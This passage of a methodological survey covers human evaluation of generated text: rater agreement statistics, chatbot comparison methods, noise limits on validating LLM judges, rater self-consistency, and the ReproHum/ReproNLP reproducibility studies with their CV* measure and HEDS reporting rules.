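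That pattern is suspiciously neat for 5,822 sentences, and it is exactly what would appear if the data file listed each sentence's three scores from lowest to highest, regardless of who gave them. The "third rater" would then be whoever gave the highest score each time. Fleiss' kappa would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on which rater gave which score, but gamma would be far too high. If two people scored texts from 1 to 4 at random and someone sorted each pair of scores, gamma would be about 0.59 instead of about 0. Relying on the 0.98 would be unwise until someone has checked how the file was made.

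The dataset is also an odd test of whether readers legitimately differ about generated text, because its sentences were captions written by people, which a retrieval system had matched to photographs. There is less room for taste in judging whether a caption fits a photograph than in judging whether a sentence is fluent. Amidei and colleagues wrote that they had no information about how the ratings were collected, but Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), who created the dataset, had published the experts' instructions in an appendix.

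Part of the gap between kappa and gamma comes from the coefficients themselves. Gamma tends to give higher values than other correlation coefficients, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge. Fleiss' kappa tends to give low values for ordered scores because it counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Ordinal alpha would have been a fairer comparison for the four-point scales, though it would make no difference for yes-or-no answers, which have no near misses.

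Amidei's thesis repeats the analysis with a different kappa, which it says gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. The value for Flickr-8k is again 0.52. Partial credit should have raised it if most disagreements were small, so either many were large or the reported value was calculated without partial credit.

The thesis also offers a more direct way to study strictness, based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Test designers use it to estimate how likely a student of a given ability is to get each score. Amidei uses it to estimate how likely a given rater is to give each score to a text of a given fluency. Unlike a single coefficient, these estimates can show, for example, that two raters agree about very bad texts but that one requires greater fluency for top marks.

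### Comparing ways of rating chatbots

Researchers can also avoid much of the problem of differences in raters' strictness if they ask raters to choose between two systems. A strict rater and a lenient one may prefer the same system, even if they would give it different scores.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of rating chatbots. They tested how well each method distinguished BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, from three variants they expected to be worse. One variant had no minimum reply length, one was much smaller, and one was not trained on dialogue datasets. In some methods, crowdworkers scored a single chatbot, either after each reply or at the end of a conversation. In others, they chose between two replies as they chatted, or between two finished conversations. Some of the finished conversations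 were "self-chats", in which a chatbot talked to itself.

The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won when the question was which chatbot the rater would prefer to talk to. For the scoring methods, the team estimated this win rate by repeatedly sampling scores for the two chatbots and comparing them. A figure of 50% means no difference between the chatbots under that method.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
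|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between replies | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Score each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best in every comparison. Choosing between replies worked very well when one chatbot had no dialogue training, perhaps because someone in the middle of a conversation easily notices a reply that makes no sense. It detected no difference when the chatbots differed only in size. The scoring methods did slightly better on size, but they mostly failed to detect the effect of reply length, which is easier to notice when replies are side by side.

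The team treated a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign of a better method. But if people choose long replies because they look more impressive, a method that draws attention to length will separate the chatbots more clearly without measuring quality any better. The 93% also depends on how the team counted, since BlenderBot won only 80% of the choices over all replies. The figure rose to 93% when the team left out the first reply and gave each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the rest.

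The strictness problem also occurred in the experiment. Scores for individual chatbots depended heavily on the day the team collected them, possibly because different crowdworkers were available. If the team had collected scores for one chatbot on Monday and another on Thursday, it could have mistaken a change of raters for a difference in quality. It therefore collected scores for all four chatbots at the same time.

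Scores for whole conversations had other weaknesses. Raters' opinions of the later replies predicted their final scores better than their opinions of the earlier ones, which suggests that they partly forgot how the conversation had begun. There were also only about 68 scores per chatbot. With a standard deviation of about 1, two averages would have to differ by roughly 0.34 for the difference to be statistically significant. On preference, BlenderBot averaged 4.19, the smaller model 3.97 and the model without dialogue training 3.30. BlenderBot's lead of 0.89 over the model without dialogue training is clear, but its lead of 0.22 over the smaller model could easily be chance.

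Agreement between raters is different from the ability to tell systems apart, though the two often go together. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did and also told the systems apart better. But if raters give every chatbot a 4, they agree perfectly and their ratings don't distinguish between the chatbots. Raters who often disagree can still show which chatbot is better on average, if there are enough of them and their errors don't all favour the same chatbot.

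### How noisy ratings limit checks on LLM judges

Averaging over many texts helps less when researchers use human scores to check an LLM judge text by text, because the noise in each human score limits how well any judge can appear to perform.

Suppose that each human score is the text's true quality plus random error, some of which comes from raters who would score the same text differently on another day. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and its square root is the correlation between the human scores and true quality. If quality and error contribute equally to the variation, reliability is 0.5. An LLM judge that gave every text its true score would then correlate with the human scores at √0.5, or about 0.71.

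Two human raters with this reliability would correlate with each other at only 0.5. An LLM judge can therefore match a human rater more closely than another human does. This is one reason that earlier work cited by James warns against treating human agreement as a strict upper limit on a model's performance.

The same calculation shows how much the reliability of the human scores matters for a correlation of 0.4, like those in Yang and colleagues' survey:

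| Reliability of human scores | Highest expected correlation | Judge's estimated correlation with true quality, if 0.4 with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

A team can raise the limit by averaging several raters' scores for each text. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three such raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75. If different people rate different texts, differences in their strictness add to the error and lower the limit.

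This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If they all favour long replies, their shared preference will look like reliable information about quality. An LLM judge that also favours long replies could then correlate better with the human scores than a judge that measured quality perfectly.

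## What happens when evaluations are repeated, and the reporting rules proposed

The most direct test of reliability is to collect the ratings again and compare the results. Researchers have asked the same people to judge the same items twice and, on a larger scale, have repeated whole experiments with new raters.

### The same rater, two weeks later

Many papers measure agreement between raters, but very few check whether the same rater gives the same judgment twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, and found 56 that did. Most of the others had no reason to check, but 56 is still very few. When these papers reported the time between the two judgments, both were usually made in a single session, so raters may have remembered their first answers.

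The team then ran its own test with a two-week gap. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again. The table shows how often two answers matched:

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
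| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters changed about a quarter of their answers when they repeated the tasks. Even the most consistent rater changed 18.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result. But the study used texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the rate for ordinary texts is probably lower. The tasks also involved labelling existing text, and ratings of generated text may be more or less stable.

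Two different raters disagreed 33% of the time, and the same rater disagreed with their own earlier answer 26% of the time, so much of the disagreement between people may come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. This complicates Amidei and colleagues' argument that careful raters disagree because they differ in taste and knowledge, since someone with a settled taste should give the same answer twice.

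Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing raters' self-consistency with the agreement between raters would separate matters of opinion, where each rater is consistent but raters differ, from ambiguous texts, where each rater's answers also vary. Their test did not support this. Two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they barely agreed on some tasks (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their labels did not predict how consistent the raters had been.

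### Why most evaluations can't be repeated

ReproHum, a UK-funded project with partner labs in several countries, set out to repeat published evaluations under controlled conditions and learn what makes them reproducible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the original plan failed. They started with papers from ACL and the journal TACL and lost most of them along the way:

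| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Published 2018–2022, with the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Author replied to emails | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Team obtained every detail it needed for at least one experiment | 15 |

The team first dropped 61 papers, including some with no evaluation of their own, some that needed specialists such as doctors, and some that would have required paying raters more than $2,000. The team could have repeated fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 from public information alone. Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often left the job, usually a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies refused for business reasons. The paper gives the final success rate as 13%, which matches 15 of the 116 suitable papers. Those 15 are 8% of all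 177 papers.

The other evaluations may still be right, but nobody can check them by repeating them. The experiments that the team could examine closely are more worrying, because it found flaws in five of the six it chose to repeat. The flaws included wrong figures in the published paper, a failed attempt to shuffle the items, and a method of combining scores that favoured one preferred rater. In one case, authors barred raters who failed an attention check from further work but kept the ratings they had already given.

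Repeating a flawed experiment exactly would show only whether the flaw produces the same numbers again. The project therefore decided to standardise experiments, correct them where necessary, and have two labs repeat each one.

Good documentation doesn't remove every obstacle to repeating an evaluation. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated an evaluation of software that finds errors in translations. The original authors had published their code and guidelines, but the rating interface no longer ran because software it relied on had changed. The team could repeat the evaluation only because the original authors had kept a working copy. They also found that the original analysis script discarded less than 4% of the ratings without warning.

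### Measuring how close two results are

Different experiments use different scales, so comparing reproductions requires a measure that doesn't depend on the units. In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, Belz (2021) borrowed one from metrology, the science of measurement, where repeated measurements normally vary somewhat. Seven weighings of an ancient neck ring at the British Museum ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, partly because conservators had cleaned it between weighings.

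The measure is the small-sample coefficient of variation, CV*, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives it as

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

and multiplies the result by 100. Here n is the number of scores, counting the original and its repeats, m is their mean, and s* is a corrected standard deviation. The ordinary standard deviation, s, tends to be too low in small samples, so

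s* = s / c₄(n), where c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

and Γ is the gamma function. The correction factor c₄ is about 0.80 for two scores and 0.89 for three. If a scale doesn't start at 0, the scores must first be shifted so that it does. Otherwise the same gap would look smaller on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 4.

Take a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Its average readability, from 1 to 5, was 4.71 in the original evaluation and 3.85 in a repeat:

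1. Subtract 1 from each score, which gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Their mean is 3.28 and their standard deviation is 0.608.
3. Divide 0.608 by 0.798 to get s* = 0.762.
4. CV* is 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 0.261, or about 26%.

With only two scores, this calculation is nearly the same as dividing the gap by the mean (0.86 / 3.28 = 0.262). Based on the values they have seen so far, the organisers of the repeat evaluations call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and higher values poor.

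These labels need care because CV* depends on whether a team counts items with errors or items without them. In another experiment, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's scientific definitions in the original evaluation and 57% in the repeat, which gives a CV* of 112. If the teams had instead reported the share of definitions without an agreed error, 84% and 43%, CV* would have been 64. Scores near zero also cause problems. If one team counts no repetitions in a system's output and another counts one or more, CV* is always 199.4, the highest possible value for two scores.

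### What the repeated evaluations found

Most of the repeats appeared through ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which teams rerun published evaluations and report the results in a common format. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, add eight reproductions and pool them with the two previous years. The table covers 26 experiments, where an experiment means one quality criterion on one dataset. By the organisers' bands, eight have good CV* values, 13 medium and five poor. (This mixes experiments with one repeat and experiments with two, which aren't strictly comparable.)

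The scores often changed when an evaluation was repeated, but the ranking did not. In the storybook experiment, the new raters gave lower scores to all three sources of questions, including the human-written ones, but ranked them in the same order. Such results are therefore more reliable for deciding which system is better than for deciding whether a system's readability is above 4.

Belz separately measures the share of system pairs that keep their order when an evaluation is repeated. Across the 22 reproductions that ReproHum labs contributed in 2024 and 2025, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected from random rankings. Eleven of the 22 matched the original on every pair. This is better agreement than the CV* values suggest, but the other eleven still changed the order of at least one pair. Some of those changes were between systems with nearly equal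 scores, where a swap is unsurprising.

Results also varied within a single study. When a lab repeated an evaluation of systems that infer the intent behind news headlines, two of the three system pairs kept their order on social acceptability, but the ranking on overall quality was exactly reversed.

Two repeats of the same experiment can give opposite results, so a single repeat may mislead. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports on two labs that each had four people rate meeting summaries. One lab's scores correlated with the original scores at 0.99, and the other's at 0.01.

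In 2025 the organisers tried to settle three such conflicts by giving the raters' task to language models. In two of the three, the models' results agreed with the original study rather than with a conflicting repeat. Belz and colleagues conclude that the evaluations that agree with one another are more likely to be right, but they don't try to explain why the others differ. The agreement is weak evidence, since the models may share a bias with one group of raters, and researchers check LLM judges against human ratings.

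### One evaluation, repeated twice

Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, a 2020 paper by Atanasova and colleagues, who had built two systems that explain why a news claim is true or false. One learned only to produce explanations, while the other also learned to predict the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues claimed that this joint training led to better explanations.

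Raters read a claim, its verdict and three explanations, one from each of two systems and one by a human fact-checker. They ranked the explanations for coverage, meaning whether they included the important points, with ties allowed. Loakman and Lin used 40 claims and the original instructions, with references to other tasks removed. Their raters were three PhD students with experience in fact-checking or related work, and paying them cost £45 in total.

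These are the average ranks, where 1 is best, along with those from a second lab at Peking University:

| | Human-written | Explanation training only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Loakman and Lin | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Second lab | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.62 |

Loakman and Lin conclude that they reproduced the finding, and the order of the three averages is the same. They calculated their CV* values of 6.5 to 8.5 without shifting the ranks to start at 0. With the shift, the values are between about 15 and 20, which is medium rather than good.

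The second lab's raters put the human-written explanations last. Only one of the three pairwise rankings matches the original, so Belz and Thomson describe the reproducibility of this repeat as very poor. But the matching ranking is between the two systems, which is the comparison behind the original paper's claim. Joint training came out ahead in all three experiments. If the two systems were equally good, both repeats would agree with the original by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is modest support. The second lab did not reproduce the finding that people write better explanations than either system, which might have seemed the safer one.

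The data also had problems. Some of the original raters had judged about 80 items and others only 39, and neither lab could reproduce the published averages from the original ratings. Belz and Thomson list averages for Loakman and Lin's repeat that differ slightly from Loakman and Lin's own (1.62, 2.05 and 1.78), but none of these problems changes the order.

A conclusion can also survive when the scores behind it collapse. In the translation experiment, the original raters confirmed 36% of the omissions that the software had flagged, while Plátek and colleagues' raters confirmed 14%. Both groups confirmed only about 2% of flagged additions, so the finding that the software is better at detecting omissions stands. Someone deciding whether to use it would still care a great deal whether it is right 36% or 14% of the time. (The paper gives the CV* for this drop as 19.56, but the formula gives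 about 87.)

### Which designs gave steadier results

In the pooled ReproNLP results, Belz and colleagues found that CV* was under 23 in all but one of the experiments with seven or more raters. Relative judgments, where raters compare outputs, averaged a CV* of 16, compared with 23 for direct scores. Offering few possible answers also seemed to help. Of the nine experiments with a CV* under 11, seven gave raters three options or fewer. The two worst results came from experiments that asked raters to count things, such as repetitions or false statements.

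These patterns are suggestive, but 26 experiments are too few to separate the causes. Many of the experiments with large groups also used comparisons or simple questions. Part of the advantage of comparisons is built into the measure, since a lenient group of raters can raise every direct score but can't prefer every system to every other. Small groups also sometimes did well, as in one study with three raters that had a CV* under 10 on all three of its criteria.

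### Rules for running and reporting evaluations

Several of the proposed remedies predate ReproHum. In 2019, van der Lee and colleagues advised researchers to define each criterion, recruit enough raters and justify the number, and show items in random or balanced order. They preferred 7-point scales with several questions per criterion, or rankings. They also advised researchers to report agreement with a confidence interval, alongside percent agreement, and to consider preregistration (publishing a study's plan before running it).

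Howcroft and colleagues focused on what a reader needs to know what raters judged. They proposed that papers report at least the system's task, input and output, the name and definition of each criterion, the exact question or instructions, the possible answers, and how raters gave them.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), which Shimorina and Belz introduced in 2021, is a standard form that builds on both sets of advice. It covers the paper and its resources, the systems, the raters and design, the criteria, and ethics. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) splits several broad questions into narrower ones. For example, one question about the kind of raters became four, about their expertise, their payment, whether the authors knew them, and whether any were authors themselves. The form now has separate entries for agreement between raters and raters' agreement with themselves. Authors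 can fill in the form online before the study, use it for preregistration, and later attach it to the paper as an appendix.

Each rule addresses a different failure:

| Failure | Remedy | Cost to authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what raters judged | Define the criterion and print the exact question | A few lines |
| The result depends on who did the rating | Recruit more raters | More payments |
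| One badly worded question distorts the scores | Ask several questions per criterion | Longer sessions |
| An item's position affects its score | Randomise the order and check that it worked | A little programming |
| Authors pick the analysis that favours their system | Preregister | Less freedom to change plans |
| Details disappear when a student leaves | Complete a datasheet and archive the materials | Time on a long form |

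The rules about reporting take the least work, and there is little excuse for ignoring them. Other rules can quickly add work. If three raters judge 200 summaries, asking three questions about fluency instead of one raises the number of answers from 600 to 1,800. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that HEDS takes time and effort, especially the first time, but argue that the gain in rigour is worth it.

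A completed form can still be too vague to use. Belz and colleagues found that authors could believe they had covered everything in HEDS when their descriptions left room for misinterpretation. They suggest asking an outsider to fill in the form from the paper to see where they get stuck. No form would have caught the faulty analysis script either, because finding it took someone with access to the code and the ratings.

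Researchers' attitudes seem to be improving. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) compared two surveys and found views and experience moving towards better practice. Mei and colleagues' survey showed that published papers still need to improve.

### Where the advice is disputed

The preference for 7-point scales conflicts with the ReproNLP pattern, where experiments with few response options had more consistent results. But a 7-point clarity scale gave very consistent results in one experiment with 60 raters (CV* of 3.4), so the number of raters may matter more. Fewer options also make it harder to record small differences.

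Van der Lee and colleagues want every study to report agreement between raters, and Amidei and colleagues want correlation reported with it. Belz and Thomson question whether agreement is the right measure, since rankings can stay the same when individual scores don't. They suggest that a small repeat before the main experiment might be a better test. The fact-checking study supports their doubt. Alpha for coverage was only 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in Loakman and Lin's repeat, well below Krippendorff's cut-off, but the comparison between the two systems came out the same way. Still, agreement takes almost no work to calculate once several people have rated the same items, while a repeat needs new raters.

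HEDS asks authors to match their criterion to one in a standard taxonomy so that readers can compare studies. Howcroft and colleagues' coders agreed poorly when they tried something similar with published papers. Authors know what they meant and may do better, but two teams could still match the same question to different criteria. Reporting the exact wording of the question is safer, because readers can then judge for themselves.

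ReproHum first tried to match every detail of the original experiments, then abandoned this as infeasible. Belz and Thomson argue that a sound evaluation should produce similar results despite minor differences, such as a small change to the interface. If they are right, authors don't need to record everything, but nobody yet knows which details affect the results. Until more repeat studies show this, the main argument for a long reporting form is that authors can record a detail in a minute during the study but may be unable to recover it two years later.
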